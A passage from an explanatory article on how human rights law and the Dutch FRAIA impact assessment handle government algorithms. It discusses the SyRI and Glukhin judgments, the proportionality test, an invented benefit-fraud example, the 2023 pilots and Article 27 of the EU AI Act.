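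The EU's AI Act fills part of the first gap. A person significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system, a category that includes many recruitment tools, can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. She has this right even if a human recruiter makes the decision. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the right applies from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, including those that define them, so it is doubtful that applicants can rely on the right yet.

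Xenidis, writing after both the AI Act and the ruling, still lists a lack of transparency and difficult access to the courts among the remaining gaps. Requests for information may produce little. In France, for example, civil society organisations asked for details of a system that the family benefits agency uses to score the risk posed by claimants. They obtained some source code for earlier models, but none for the one in use.

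### Testing algorithms like medicines

In her 2022 talk Gerards recommended both supervision and measures taken before an algorithm comes into use. She described an early idea of this kind, which she had heard at a workshop, in the Utrecht University interview. Authorities might certify algorithms as they do food or medicines, asking whether anyone has tested the product before it reaches the market, what data it contains and what side effects it has. Gerards thought this could help but saw a difficulty with self-learning systems, which can become "smarter, but also more stupid" and move away from their original purpose as they take in new data.

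A self-learning program is harder to approve than a pill, because it may change after approval while the pill's composition stays the same. A regulator could approve one fixed version and require a new test after each significant change, but that would remove much of the advantage of a system that keeps learning. Xenidis recommends testing and monitoring before, during and after introduction, and wants equality bodies and civil society organisations involved. This is closer to how medicines are regulated in practice, since doctors keep reporting side effects after approval.

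Even a program that never changes needs continued testing. The same hiring tool may select women and men equally at one company and unequally at another, because different people apply. An inspector would see this immediately by asking each employer for interview rates by sex, but a certificate from the supplier's laboratory would not show it. Ethnicity is harder to check because the GDPR in principle forbids processing such data, and without it neither the employer nor the inspector can calculate the rates. Xenidis counts limits on collecting and processing data among the remaining gaps.

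## Weighing an algorithm's benefits against its harm to rights

A hiring tool that selects men twice as often as women puts women at a disadvantage, but the employer may still be able to justify it. The ECHR similarly allows states to justify interfering with privacy or free expression. Proportionality tends to be the hard part for algorithms, because almost all of them serve a respectable aim, such as catching fraud or saving staff time.

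### The proportionality test

A full proportionality review has five questions:

1. How serious is the interference with the right?
2. What aim does the measure serve, and how important is that aim?
3. Does the measure achieve the aim?
4. Would a less harmful means do?
5. Does the gain justify the harm that remains?

The requirements for the aim and the final weighing come directly from the Convention and the Strasbourg case law. Article 8 lists the permitted aims and requires an interference to be "necessary in a democratic society". The Court takes this to mean that the interference must meet a pressing social need, be supported by relevant and sufficient reasons, and be proportionate to its aim. The seriousness of the interference also matters, chiefly because the Court gives states less discretion when a measure affects an especially important part of someone's life or identity.

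The Court is less consistent in considering whether a measure works and whether a milder one would do. It skips these questions in some judgments and otherwise usually considers them as part of one overall assessment. Gerards treats them as separate elements in the textbook *General Principles of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2019), and had argued in a 2013 article that the Court should use them more. This is good advice for algorithms, because a court that goes straight to the overall balance may assume the software works and so weigh a benefit that doesn't exist.

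### Two systems in court

SyRI was a Dutch system for detecting benefit, allowance and tax fraud. It linked 17 broad categories of personal data from many public bodies and applied a risk model to them. If the model marked someone as worth investigating, the authorities received a risk report. Civil society organisations and a trade union federation challenged the legislation behind SyRI, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation violated Article 8.

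The court accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate and important aim and that the state may use new technology for it. It also held that a state introducing such technology has a special responsibility to strike the right balance with privacy, and that the SyRI legislation failed to do so. The state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could otherwise adapt their behaviour, so the court could not check how the system worked. The authorities also did not have to tell people that their data had been processed. The government had used SyRI only in "problem neighbourhoods", and without more information nobody could rule out that it discriminated against poorer residents or people with a migration background. The court also thought that the law allowed the use of too much data and required too little independent review in advance. The state did not appeal.

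The judges found that the state had made it impossible to tell whether SyRI was inaccurate or biased, and they counted this against the state. That helps claimants who challenge opaque systems, although in this case organisations were challenging a law and no individual had to prove what the system had done to them.

In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), facial recognition evidently worked. Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro in August 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of a protester who was facing prison. The police found pictures of the journey on Telegram, identified Glukhin, and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, then about €280, for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration using a "quickly (de)assembled object". Glukhin complained that the police had used facial recognition to identify and locate him. The government neither admitted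 nor clearly denied this, and the Strasbourg Court accepted his account because nothing else explained how the police had found him so quickly.

The Court found violations of Articles 8 and 10. It strongly doubted that Russian law regulated the technology well enough, but decided the privacy complaint on whether the interference was necessary. It reasoned that facial recognition is very intrusive and that using it live to find someone requires the highest level of justification. The offence in this case was minor, and the protester had been peaceful and endangered nobody. The Court also feared that such use would discourage others from protesting. Because it did not rule out facial recognition for serious crimes, the judgment gives police forces a reason to limit their use of the technology but not to abandon it.

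### The same test before an algorithm is in use

Both judgments came after the authorities had used the systems. With FRAIA, an organisation does the weighing while it can still change or drop its plans. Gerards, Mirko Tobias Schäfer, Arthur Vankan and Iris Muis wrote it in 2021 for the Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations. The ministry's English version, *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022), is a long questionnaire that lawyers, data scientists, project leaders and others discuss and fill in together.

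The questionnaire has four parts. In "Why?", the team describes the problem, the objective and the legal basis. "What?" covers the data and the algorithm, including accuracy and bias. In "How?", the team sets out what staff will do with the output, how the organisation will explain the system to the public, and who will monitor it. The last part deals with fundamental rights in seven steps:

1. Identify the rights that the algorithm affects.
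2. Check whether specific legislation, such as the GDPR, already settles the matter.
3. Grade the interference as serious (red), medium (yellow) or less serious (green).
4. State the objectives.
5. Judge whether the algorithm is likely to achieve them.
6. Look for alternatives and for ways to reduce the harm.
7. Decide whether the objectives are weighty enough to justify the harm that remains.

The grade determines how much evidence the team needs in the later steps. Gerards, Muis and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes*, the explanatory document for the current version. An algorithm that uses data on sexual behaviour to decide who may give blood affects a core aspect of privacy, and a rejected donor cannot get around the decision. This is a serious interference, so the organisation must thoroughly investigate whether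 the algorithm makes blood safer and whether a laboratory test could do the same. An app that uses anonymous data to suggest quieter cycling routes affects only a marginal aspect of autonomy, and cyclists can ignore its suggestions, so it does not matter much if the app works poorly.

This is a sensible way to use limited time, but it depends heavily on a judgement that the authors admit is subjective. They want team members to discuss how close the affected interest is to the core of the right until the team agrees. The authors leave less room for judgement about unequal treatment. If an algorithm distinguishes, directly or indirectly, on a protected ground such as sex or religion, the interference is almost always serious.

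### The 2026 version

In February 2026, Gerards, Muis and colleagues (2026) published a second version of *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes*, which shortened the questionnaire to 52 pages and moved most of the explanation to the separate document. They revised it to respond to users' complaints and to match the EU's AI Act. The team doing the assessment now checks near the start whether the Act prohibits the system, and if it does, the assessment ends.

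The rights part has changed most since 2022. The team grades the seriousness of the interference, and examines effectiveness and alternatives, only if specific legislation and case law leave the question open. After examining effectiveness, and again after examining alternatives, the team must ask whether using the algorithm is reasonable given the seriousness of the interference. If it isn't, the team must stop and go "back to the drawing board". The 2022 text was softer. For example, it said that doubts about necessity gave "very good reason to consider" not using the algorithm.

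The final weighing has moved to a new closing part. There the team weighs everything together, including costs, efficiency and environmental impact, and writes advice for the responsible official or politician, who must explicitly accept or reject any remaining risks. Gerards and colleagues concede that this weighing can never be entirely rational, because nobody can objectively compare privacy with savings. The broader weighing makes the advice more complete, but it now includes an organisation's own savings alongside the rights of the people it assesses, and a team under budget pressure may give the savings too much weight.

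Generative AI fits the questionnaire less easily. A municipality that buys a ready-made language model usually cannot find out which data the supplier used to train it. The explanatory document therefore tells teams to assume the model is biased, define a concrete use, and examine the output.

### An invented example

Suppose a municipality pays benefits to 10,000 people, of whom 300 (3%) are committing fraud. It can investigate 500 people a year, and an investigation includes a home visit. The municipality considers buying a risk model trained on its old investigations. One alternative is to compare what claimants report with payroll records and investigate the largest differences. Ethnic minorities make up 2,000 of the claimants and commit fraud at the same 3% rate as everyone else. A trial gives these results for 500 investigations:

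| Method | Fraud cases found | Innocent people investigated | Share of innocent minority claimants investigated | Share of other innocent claimants investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 15 | 485 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Risk model | 90 | 410 | 8.8% | 3.1% |
| Payroll comparison | 80 | 420 | 4.3% | 4.3% |

The model gives points for frequent changes of address, which are more common among the minority claimants, although it does not use ethnicity itself. The Dutch ban on racial discrimination covers social security, so the team's lawyer must first check whether equality law allows the difference. For indirect discrimination, this involves roughly the same questions as the rest of the test.

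The team should rate the interference as serious, because an innocent minority claimant is almost three times as likely as other innocent claimants to get a home visit. Protecting public money is a legitimate and fairly important aim, and the model serves it well. It finds six times as many cases as random selection does, although 82% of the people it selects have done nothing wrong.

The payroll comparison finds 80 cases without treating the groups differently, so the model's advantage is only ten cases a year. According to the explanatory document, an organisation cannot call a seriously harmful algorithm necessary if a realistic and less harmful alternative exists. The model fails this test, so the team has to start again.

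If payroll records were unavailable, the team would have to weigh detecting 75 extra fraud cases a year against the unequal burden on innocent people. At €2,000 a case, the gain is €150,000 a year. No formula determines how many home visits that would justify, but the 2022 version rejects a fictitious fraud model with a similar problem.

The result depends on how the team grades the interference with rights. A team that graded it "medium" could more easily accept the risk model for the sake of ten extra cases. The result also depends on having figures by ethnicity, which data protection law makes difficult to collect. Without the last two columns of the table, the risk model looks like the best of the three.

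### The pilots

The main evidence on whether FRAIA changes what governments do comes from 15 pilots carried out in 2023. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes pilots at 14 organisations, including municipalities, two provinces, the tax authority and the military police. One pilot was unfinished when the paper was written. The standard format was five hours of discussion over two or three sessions, led by outside supervisors, followed by an evaluation with a fixed list of questions.

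Participants were generally positive, including those who had started out sceptical. They valued hearing from colleagues in other fields and said they better understood why rights mattered. They also complained that the process took a lot of time and overlapped with the privacy assessment required by the GDPR, and that some questions were unclear or irrelevant. Five hours was ample for many cases but too short for several others. Some external developers wanted to charge their clients for the time. Many organisations were unsure when they had answered a question well enough.

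Straatman and colleagues report no specific change to any algorithm. They do report that one participant said FRAIA had revealed things the organisation needed to act on, and that some cases went back to the responsible managers because of ethical problems unrelated to fundamental rights. The evaluation's design made changes hard to detect, because Utrecht University in principle did not see the completed questionnaires and the evaluation directly followed the sessions. Almost all the organisations were also assessing an algorithm they had already built or were already using, which is more expensive to change.

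The evaluators were not independent either. Utrecht University developed FRAIA, supervised eight of the pilots and co-wrote the report, and Muis is an author of both the tool and the evaluation. The other supervisor, Rijks ICT Gilde, belongs to the ministry that commissioned the tool. The evaluators acknowledge that the organisations volunteered, which probably made the feedback more favourable and the pilots less likely to include highly controversial algorithms. The pilots are therefore decent evidence that willing officials find the discussions useful, but they barely show whether FRAIA protects anyone's rights.

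Even so, more than 20 Dutch government organisations had made FRAIA their standard for medium- and high-risk algorithms by July 2024, according to Muis's *FRAIA* (2024). But Julia Straatman says in the Government of the Netherlands' *FRAIA in Action* (2024), an interview about the pilots, that it often remains a one-off exercise. She praises Rotterdam, which screens every algorithm for whether it needs a FRAIA and requires someone to sign off on the results.

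### Assess or ban?

In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on risk profiling. The demand challenges FRAIA's premise that an organisation can judge each system on its merits. If some kinds of system are unacceptable in principle, an internal assessment may do harm by making them look respectable. A municipality could answer its critics with a completed questionnaire, written by a team that includes the project leader and often the client who wants the system.

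The pilots give this worry some support. Straatman and colleagues warn that organisations may treat FRAIA as a box to tick, and most of the algorithms in the pilots already existed when they were assessed. Muis presents two justice-sector cases, a tool that matches people with legal aid lawyers and one that helps prepare case files for judges. Both assessments concluded that the risk was low. Those conclusions may well be correct, but they do not show that a team will reject a system its managers want.

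The best reply comes from the FRAIA's own texts. In the 2022 version's fictional fraud example, the risk to a protected group is "so problematic that the benefits of using the algorithm do not outweigh them". In the 2026 explanatory document, Gerards and colleagues write that risk profiling by race can (almost) never be justified. The pilot report says that the FRAIA "does not test; it facilitates", and that a negative outcome is a reason to revise or stop a project, but a positive one does not mean the project should go ahead.

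This answers the charge that the method is biased towards approval, but not the concern about who applies it, because a team can grade the harm too low and no outsider has to check. Where the authors think the answer is almost always no, as with profiling by race, a ban would be safer and take less work than asking each municipality to decide. The case for banning risk profiling as a whole is weaker, and much depends on how the ban defines it. A ban broad enough to cover the payroll comparison in the example would leave the municipality with random checks, which find far less fraud and subject more innocent people to home visits.

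### Article 27 of the AI Act

EU law will add some outside control. Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. The same duty applies to companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. They must all describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it may affect, what specific harms it risks, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must also notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

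Gerards and colleagues have marked the questions in the 2026 version of FRAIA that correspond to the requirements of Article 27 of the AI Act, so a Dutch public body can use it for the assessment required there. They could not guarantee an exact match because the EU had not yet published an official template. FRAIA also covers simple algorithms that are not AI under the Act. More importantly, it contains the proportionality test, while Article 27 lists what an organisation must describe but does not expressly require it to weigh benefits against harm. Using both would give a regulator a reasoned judgement to examine.

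The duty was to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission has proposed postponing it to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as welfare and policing. The Dutch cabinet has said that in the meantime government bodies must carry out a human rights assessment for all new high-risk algorithms. However, Straatman and colleagues noted in 2024 that organisations were not obliged to use FRAIA.
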